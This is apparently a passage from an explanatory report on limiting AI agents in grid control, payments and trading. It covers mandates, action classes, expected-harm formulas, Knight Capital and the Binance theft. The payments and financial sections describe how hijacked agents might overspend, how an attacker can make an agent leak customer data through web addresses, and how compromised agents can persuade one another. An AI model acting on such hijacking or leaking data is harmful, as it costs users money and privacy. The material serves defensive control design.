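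The benefit comes from independence. Suppose the ordinary controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. If the two failures are independent, the expected rate of accidents is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ per year},$$

or one in 1,000 years. If an agent runs the ordinary controls and can also change the 10-bar limit, a single bad decision can defeat both systems, and the rate could approach one in ten years. The same applies if both systems rely on one faulty sensor. An agent should therefore have no ability to alter the safety system, however good its record.

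A shutdown isn't always safe, though. Operators can usually make a chemical process safe by turning everything off, but turning off a power grid does harm by cutting a city's electricity. For cases like this, the joint guidance calls for a way to fall back to traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the change. It also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills that manual control requires. A fallback that nobody has practised may therefore fail when it is needed.

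### Agents in grid operations

Several organisations introduced agents into grid work in 2026, mostly to help operators understand information. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, worked with the software company OATI to add generative and agentic AI to its outage management system, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*. Its operators had been spending long hours reviewing outage information. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs the analysis tools in a control room and briefs the operators on the results. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built a similar "co-pilot" called GridMind.

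A Chinese hydropower company launched what *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (Wang, 2026) calls the country's first "AI-powered intelligent operating model". It covers a very large site in Sichuan, a 10-gigawatt base of hydro, wind and solar power. An "operating model" could mean anything from better forecasts to direct control, so the launch isn't good evidence that agents run turbines alone.

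A research proposal from South China University of Technology goes further than these assistants. The journalist Zhu (2026) describes its three phases in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* ("New study proposes a grid dispatch framework for large-model agents"). Specialised agents first help with forecasting, accident analysis and emergencies. Agents then spread to the desks that handle load, generation, security and markets. In the last phase, a hierarchy of agents dispatches power from end to end under human supervision. The agents may choose only from a set of safe actions, people can take over, and the agents get more control only as they prove reliable in low-risk work.

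One of the proposed checks is the N-1 rule, a standard requirement that the grid must keep working if any single component fails. The rule shows why a fixed list of safe actions isn't enough. Suppose three identical power lines share a load of 150 megawatts equally, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 75 each, so the grid passes. Now suppose an agent asks to take one line out of service for maintenance. Nothing would overload immediately, but if another line then failed, the last one would have to carry all 150. The check should block the request, although it would have allowed it on a day when the load was 90. Software therefore has to run this calculation on the current state of the grid for each request.

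Taken together, the guidance and these projects suggest the following limits for agents built on language models today:

| What the agent would do | Freedom |
|---|---|
| Analyse exported data, forecast demand, draft maintenance plans | Act alone |
| Recommend switching a line or changing a machine's settings | An operator decides |
| Adjust equipment directly within fixed limits | Trials outside production first, then only with human intervention points and a tested fallback |
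| Make safety decisions or alter a shutdown system | No access |

The industry analyst firm Verdantix describes much the same practice in its *Market Insight*. It finds that AI adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control, under the principle that AI "must strengthen, not replace, operator control".

Advice can still cause harm in a control room, as it did at Amazon. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* acknowledges that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. An advisory agent can in effect do whatever the operator who trusts it can do, so the joint guidance recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. Utilities also need records to find out what went wrong. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who says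 that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why. Without such records, a utility has little basis for giving an agent more freedom, because it can't tell whether the agent's past recommendations were sound or operators were correcting them.

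## Payments, trading and other financial actions

An agent's payments are easier to limit, in one respect, than actions that could burst a pipe or leak a medical record, because each payment has a dollar amount. Software can compare a $9,000 payment with a $5,000 limit and refuse it without knowing what the payment is for.

Recovering money is much harder than limiting how much can be sent. Once a transfer settles, the recipient controls the money, and a thief will quickly move it on. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, and then moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. About $3 billion was frozen within days. A former FBI deputy director said that about half the stolen money had moved so many times that recovering more would be extremely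 difficult.

Even when a payment can't be recovered, someone else may cover the victim's loss. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

### Signed limits on a purchase

Some payment companies now attach limits to the agent's purchase itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025, does this with mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has permitted. The original version has three:

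- An **intent mandate** states what the user wants, with any limits on price and time.
- A **cart mandate** states the exact items, merchant and total.
- A **payment mandate** shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

A user who is present signs the final cart. If the user will be away, they sign a detailed intent mandate beforehand, and the agent can produce the cart mandate itself once an offer meets the conditions.

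Visa announced its own scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025. It replaces the card number with a token for the agent and lets the cardholder set spending limits and conditions. Visa can enforce these rules itself because the payment requests pass through its network.

Suppose the web shop's manager wants an agent to reorder packaging, using a signed mandate together with a card token that has the same limits:

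1. The manager signs an intent mandate for one order of boxes from a named supplier, costing at most $400, before 6 p.m. on Friday.
2. The agent asks the supplier for 500 boxes and receives a signed offer of $360, including delivery.
3. The payment software compares the offer with the mandate and produces a cart mandate.
4. The card network checks the payment against the token's limits, and the manager's bank runs its usual fraud checks.
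5. The bank approves the payment and the supplier ships the boxes.

A hijacked agent might try something else:

| Attempt | Limit that stops it |
|---|---|
| Pay $360 to an unknown seller | Merchant |
| Pay the supplier $4,000 | Amount |
| Place the order on Saturday | Time |
| Place a second $360 order | Number of purchases |
| Order 500 boxes of the wrong size for $360 | None |

The last attempt succeeds, but it can't cost more than $400.

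A signature proves that the manager agreed to a limit, but it doesn't enforce the limit. Someone other than the agent has to refuse payments that exceed it, and that party has to see every purchase. If two suppliers check a $400 mandate separately, both could accept orders that together exceed $400. The card network or the bank is better placed to keep the running total. The signature may also hurt the manager if she later disputes the wrong-sized boxes, because the supplier can show that she authorised the purchase.

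### Twelve classes of financial action

Payments are only one of the things agents do at a bank. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way to describe an agent's autonomy, the setting it works in, its permitted actions and the controls around it. Hsu formerly led the US regulator of national banks. Their working draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility:

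| Class | Example | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Reading a case file | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Scoring a loan | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Writing a draft filing | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalating a case | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Updating a customer record | Yes |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Closing a case | Partly |
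| A7 Communicate externally | Notifying a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Blocking a card, or trading within a cancel window | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Releasing a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Reporting suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Altering permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
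| A12 Delegate or create agents | Giving credentials to another agent | Not rated, but it extends what the agent can do |

The classes are useful for writing permissions, since a bank can list which ones an agent may use. But they don't reflect how much money is involved. A $5 wire transfer is in A9, while a $5 million trade that the bank can still cancel is in A8. Hsu and colleagues record transaction caps separately, as part of the controls.

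An internal change can also become irreversible later. If an agent replaces a supplier's bank account number, the edit seems to belong in A5 because a clerk can change it back, but after the next payment run, correcting the record won't bring back the money.

Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. This is convincing when the danger is losing money, because an agent that only reads public share prices can't make payments. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 transfers a month, each for $20,000, and one has the wrong account number. If the approvers catch 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the average loss is $17,280 a month.

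The claim is much weaker for an agent that reads two million customers' files. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive data can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent, but their classes leave out leaks caused by security flaws. An agent that can fetch any web page can also send data out by reading, because an attacker may get it to put a customer's details in the web address it requests, and the site's owner can then read them.

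An agent's blast radius also depends on how its output is used. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj give read-only retrieval their lowest impact rating only if no action follows from it. An agent that only reads the news could cause large losses if a trading program trades on its summaries.

The risk of the one-click assistant depends on whose credential is used to send the money. If the click releases the transfer through the assistant's own credential, the assistant can move funds and belongs in A9. If an employee has to log in to a separate payment system and enter the transfer there, the assistant only drafts and belongs in A3. Hsu and colleagues also give an agent a higher autonomy tier if the logs show that people approve its requests by reflex, regardless of its official settings.

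### Steps, recoverability and scope

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share they would fail to recover and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to agents. Both work for the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. Their formula is

$$\text{expected harm} \approx \left[1-(1-h)^T\right] \times m(1-\psi) \times R.$$

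Here $h$ is the chance that any one step is harmful, $T$ is the number of steps between human checkpoints, and $m$ is the size of the harm. Recoverability, $\psi$, is the chance that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. $R$ is the reachable scope, such as the number of accounts the agent can affect.

In their simulation, a session has 12 steps, and an attack worsens every factor at once. The last row below adds an assumed harm of $10,000:

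| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step is harmful | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one harmful step in 12 | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| Recoverability | 85% | 25% |
| Relative scope | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected harm | About $70 | About $17,000 |

The attack multiplies the expected harm by about 240. A company that estimated each factor from its ordinary sessions would miss nearly all of this increase. Even multiplying correct averages can mislead, because the factors get worse together. In the simulation, this method gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure was $1,775. Only 3% of sessions were under attack, but they made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

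The formula also shows how much a checkpoint is worth. Doubling the steps in an ordinary session from 12 to 24 raises the chance of a harmful action from 4.7% to 9.2%, slightly less than double. Nagaraj and Lee call the increase "super-linear", but under their formula it is sublinear. A checkpoint that people click through shouldn't count, because it doesn't interrupt anything. These inputs are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating real ones as the main unsolved problem.

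### When only a barrier is enough

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that, under certain assumptions, some harms require a preventive barrier, which is a control that makes an action impossible for the agent. Examples include withholding a permission or sending the action through a separate system with its own authorisation.

Suppose a firm will accept an average loss of at most $A$ across the worst 1% of its agent's sessions. Some sessions end in an irreversible loss of at least $\theta$, and this happens with probability $p$. The firm needs a barrier if

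$$\theta \times \min\left(1, \frac{p}{0.01}\right) > A.$$

In one example, an irreversible loss is at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss across that 1% is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or $29,500, while the firm accepts only $2,500. More review and better ways to undo actions can't reduce the average to that level, because the example assumes they don't affect irreversible losses. The cheapest acceptable design blocks about 99% of the irreversible actions.

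The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Harms add up, and controls shrink each recoverable harm by a predictable proportion.
- Only prevention reduces irreversible harm, and each irreversible loss has a known minimum size.
- The firm judges an agent by its average loss in the worst cases, against a fixed list of possible attacks.

The finding that adding reviewers doesn't help depends mostly on the second assumption, that reviewers can't stop an irreversible payment. But a person who sees a wire transfer before it is sent can stop it, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result weakens if review can block the action. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad payments, the minimum average loss falls to $5,900, which is still too high. They would have to catch about 92% to bring it down to $2,500.

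Even that would not be enough in the simulation, where most irreversible losses were well above the $50,000 minimum and the average in the worst 1% was about $148,000. Reviewers would need to catch more than 98%, and no reviewer in the experiments on approval came close. The conclusion therefore holds in this example even without the strict assumption. With smaller or rarer losses, a good approval gate could be enough.

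Nagaraj and Lee also argue that no financial reserve can buffer against irreversible harm, in which they include irrevocable payments. That claim is too strong for payments, because a bank that loses $50,000 to a thief can repay its customer from reserves or insurance even if the thief keeps the money. The argument is much stronger for exposed data, which no reserve can make private again, and for losses larger than the firm could pay. The break-even rule also fails in these ruinous cases.

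### Knight Capital and pre-trade limits

Trading firms let programs act without approval long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the failure in a 2013 order.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had a function that nobody had used for years, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. When customers' orders arrived, the old function sent orders continuously because Knight had moved the part that stopped it. The system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

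Knight's first attempt at a fix made things worse. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running the old function too. Restoring an earlier version is usually a good response to a bad release, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and the shares it had sold short. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. If the limit had been connected and losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

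The SEC had already adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must control the checks itself, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

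These checks are a good model for agents because, like a scoped credential, they work regardless of why the program is placing the order. However, each broker chooses its own limits under the rule, and a limit set far too high gives no protection.

Cryptocurrency traders may have to set such limits themselves. Binance's Agent OS lets AI agents trade on a user's account without built-in loss limits, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written summary. Users can instead set limits on a subaccount. If a user puts $1,000 in a subaccount and the agent can't borrow or transfer in more, it can lose at most $1,000. A loss limit might stop the agent sooner, for example after it lost $200.

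### Agents that fail together

A mandate limits one purchase and the market access rule limits one broker, but neither limits the total when many agents make the same decision. Suppose 100,000 people each let an agent move up to $20,000 between banks to earn more interest. If the agents all use the same model and act on a false report that one bank is failing, they could withdraw $2 billion without any agent exceeding its limit.

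Adding more agents normally makes average losses more predictable, because a few fail while the others work. Nagaraj and Lee show how a shared model undermines this. In their simulation, they calculated how much money per agent would cover losses in all but the worst 1% of cases:

| Agents | Amount needed per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 agents that fail independently | $153 |
| 256 agents on one shared model | $782 |

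Sharing a model makes the requirement about five times as high as it is for independent agents, and adding more agents won't remove the difference. The size of the difference depends on the inputs, but the mechanism is realistic because one bad model update can reach every agent at once.

Agents can also pass a fault to one another. If each compromised agent can reach five others and has a 10% chance of compromising each, it compromises 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Above an average of one, it can spread through much of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents can mislead each other in ordinary language, even without a technical flaw. If each can also message four agents and persuade 20% of them, that adds 0.8 and brings the average to 1.3. A company that checked only the technical connections would wrongly conclude that an outbreak would die out.

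Using different models helps with shared faults, and dividing agents into separate groups slows contagion, but neither is a complete solution. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents on different models can still move together if they copy one another more under stress, as human traders often do.

Stock markets have a limit for the system as a whole. US exchanges generally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, whoever is selling. A similar pause on bank withdrawals would be riskier, because it would probably alarm depositors who hadn't yet tried to withdraw their money.

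Within a bank, a shared platform can spread faults just as a shared model can. BNY, a large US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. Hsu and colleagues warn that a credential template that grants too much access on such a platform would affect every agent built from it, and that reviewing each agent separately would miss the common cause. They propose that the platform's software enforce a limit on what any of its agents can do.

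### The Binance theft

The attack on Binance took five months, according to the company's incident report, which Constantin summarises:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloads a compromised developer tool. Binance replaces his computer and resets his credentials, but the attackers have learned who his colleagues are. |
| September | A fake recruiter contacts a second engineer. After several interviews, he receives a coding test containing malware. |
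| 20 October | The attackers use a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. |
| 29 October | They use stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they empty five wallets of one cryptocurrency, then move on to others. |

The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

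People disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI is helping attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). But Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of Binance's own AI tool. The other steps relied on familiar methods such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overbroad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model".

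These views are compatible, because Zhao was speaking about crypto theft in general. AI may not have run the laundering either. Greig reports that a co-founder of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic thought it was probably automated with human oversight rather than run by an AI agent.

Segal's account also suggests that the tool was new but not decisive. It helped the attackers reach two more engineers, but the attackers already controlled a computer inside the company and might have reached them another way. If the tool had only the engineer's permissions, it mainly saved the attackers time. If it had wider access, they used it as a confused deputy to gain access that the engineer never had.

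The size of the loss depended more on what the stolen credentials could do to the signing service. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, which works out at about $26 million a minute. If the service had refused to sign more than $100 million an hour, the loss would have been roughly $400 million. Such a cap would work only if the same credentials couldn't override it, and it would sometimes delay honest customers on busy days. An exchange can also keep less money in internet-connected wallets, which limits the loss even if every other control fails.

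### What supervisors require

Financial supervisors have written few binding rules specifically for agents. In April 2026, US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk, but Hsu and colleagues note that it leaves out generative and agentic AI. A bank therefore can't rely on it to decide how much freedom an agent should have.

The exclusion doesn't exempt agents from other rules. A broker has to apply the market access checks whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent placed the order. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggested in its December 2025 annual oversight report that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, tracking their actions, restricting what they do and deciding where a person should be involved. The suggestions create no new legal duties.

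European Union law requires banks to tie a customer's authentication of most online card payments and transfers to a specific amount and payee. This works well when the customer approves a final cart, but less well when an agent chooses the shop after the customer has authenticated.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, has a framework called SAFR. Hsu and colleagues describe it as more prescriptive about the controls that apply while an agent is running than their own proposal. Their proposal would record the controls a bank has chosen and test whether they work, but would leave the choice to the bank and its regulators.

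The proposal has three levels of evidence. The bank compiles a description from its own documents and settings at the first level and tests the agent in its own environment at the second. An independent assessor runs the tests at the third. A new model, a wider set of actions or the removal of an important control would normally cancel the result.

A supervisor should be wary of relying on the first level for any agent that can move money, because it doesn't involve running the agent or trying to get past its limits. The first level compares the bank's written policies with the agent's actual settings, which could reveal that a supposedly read-only credential can also write.
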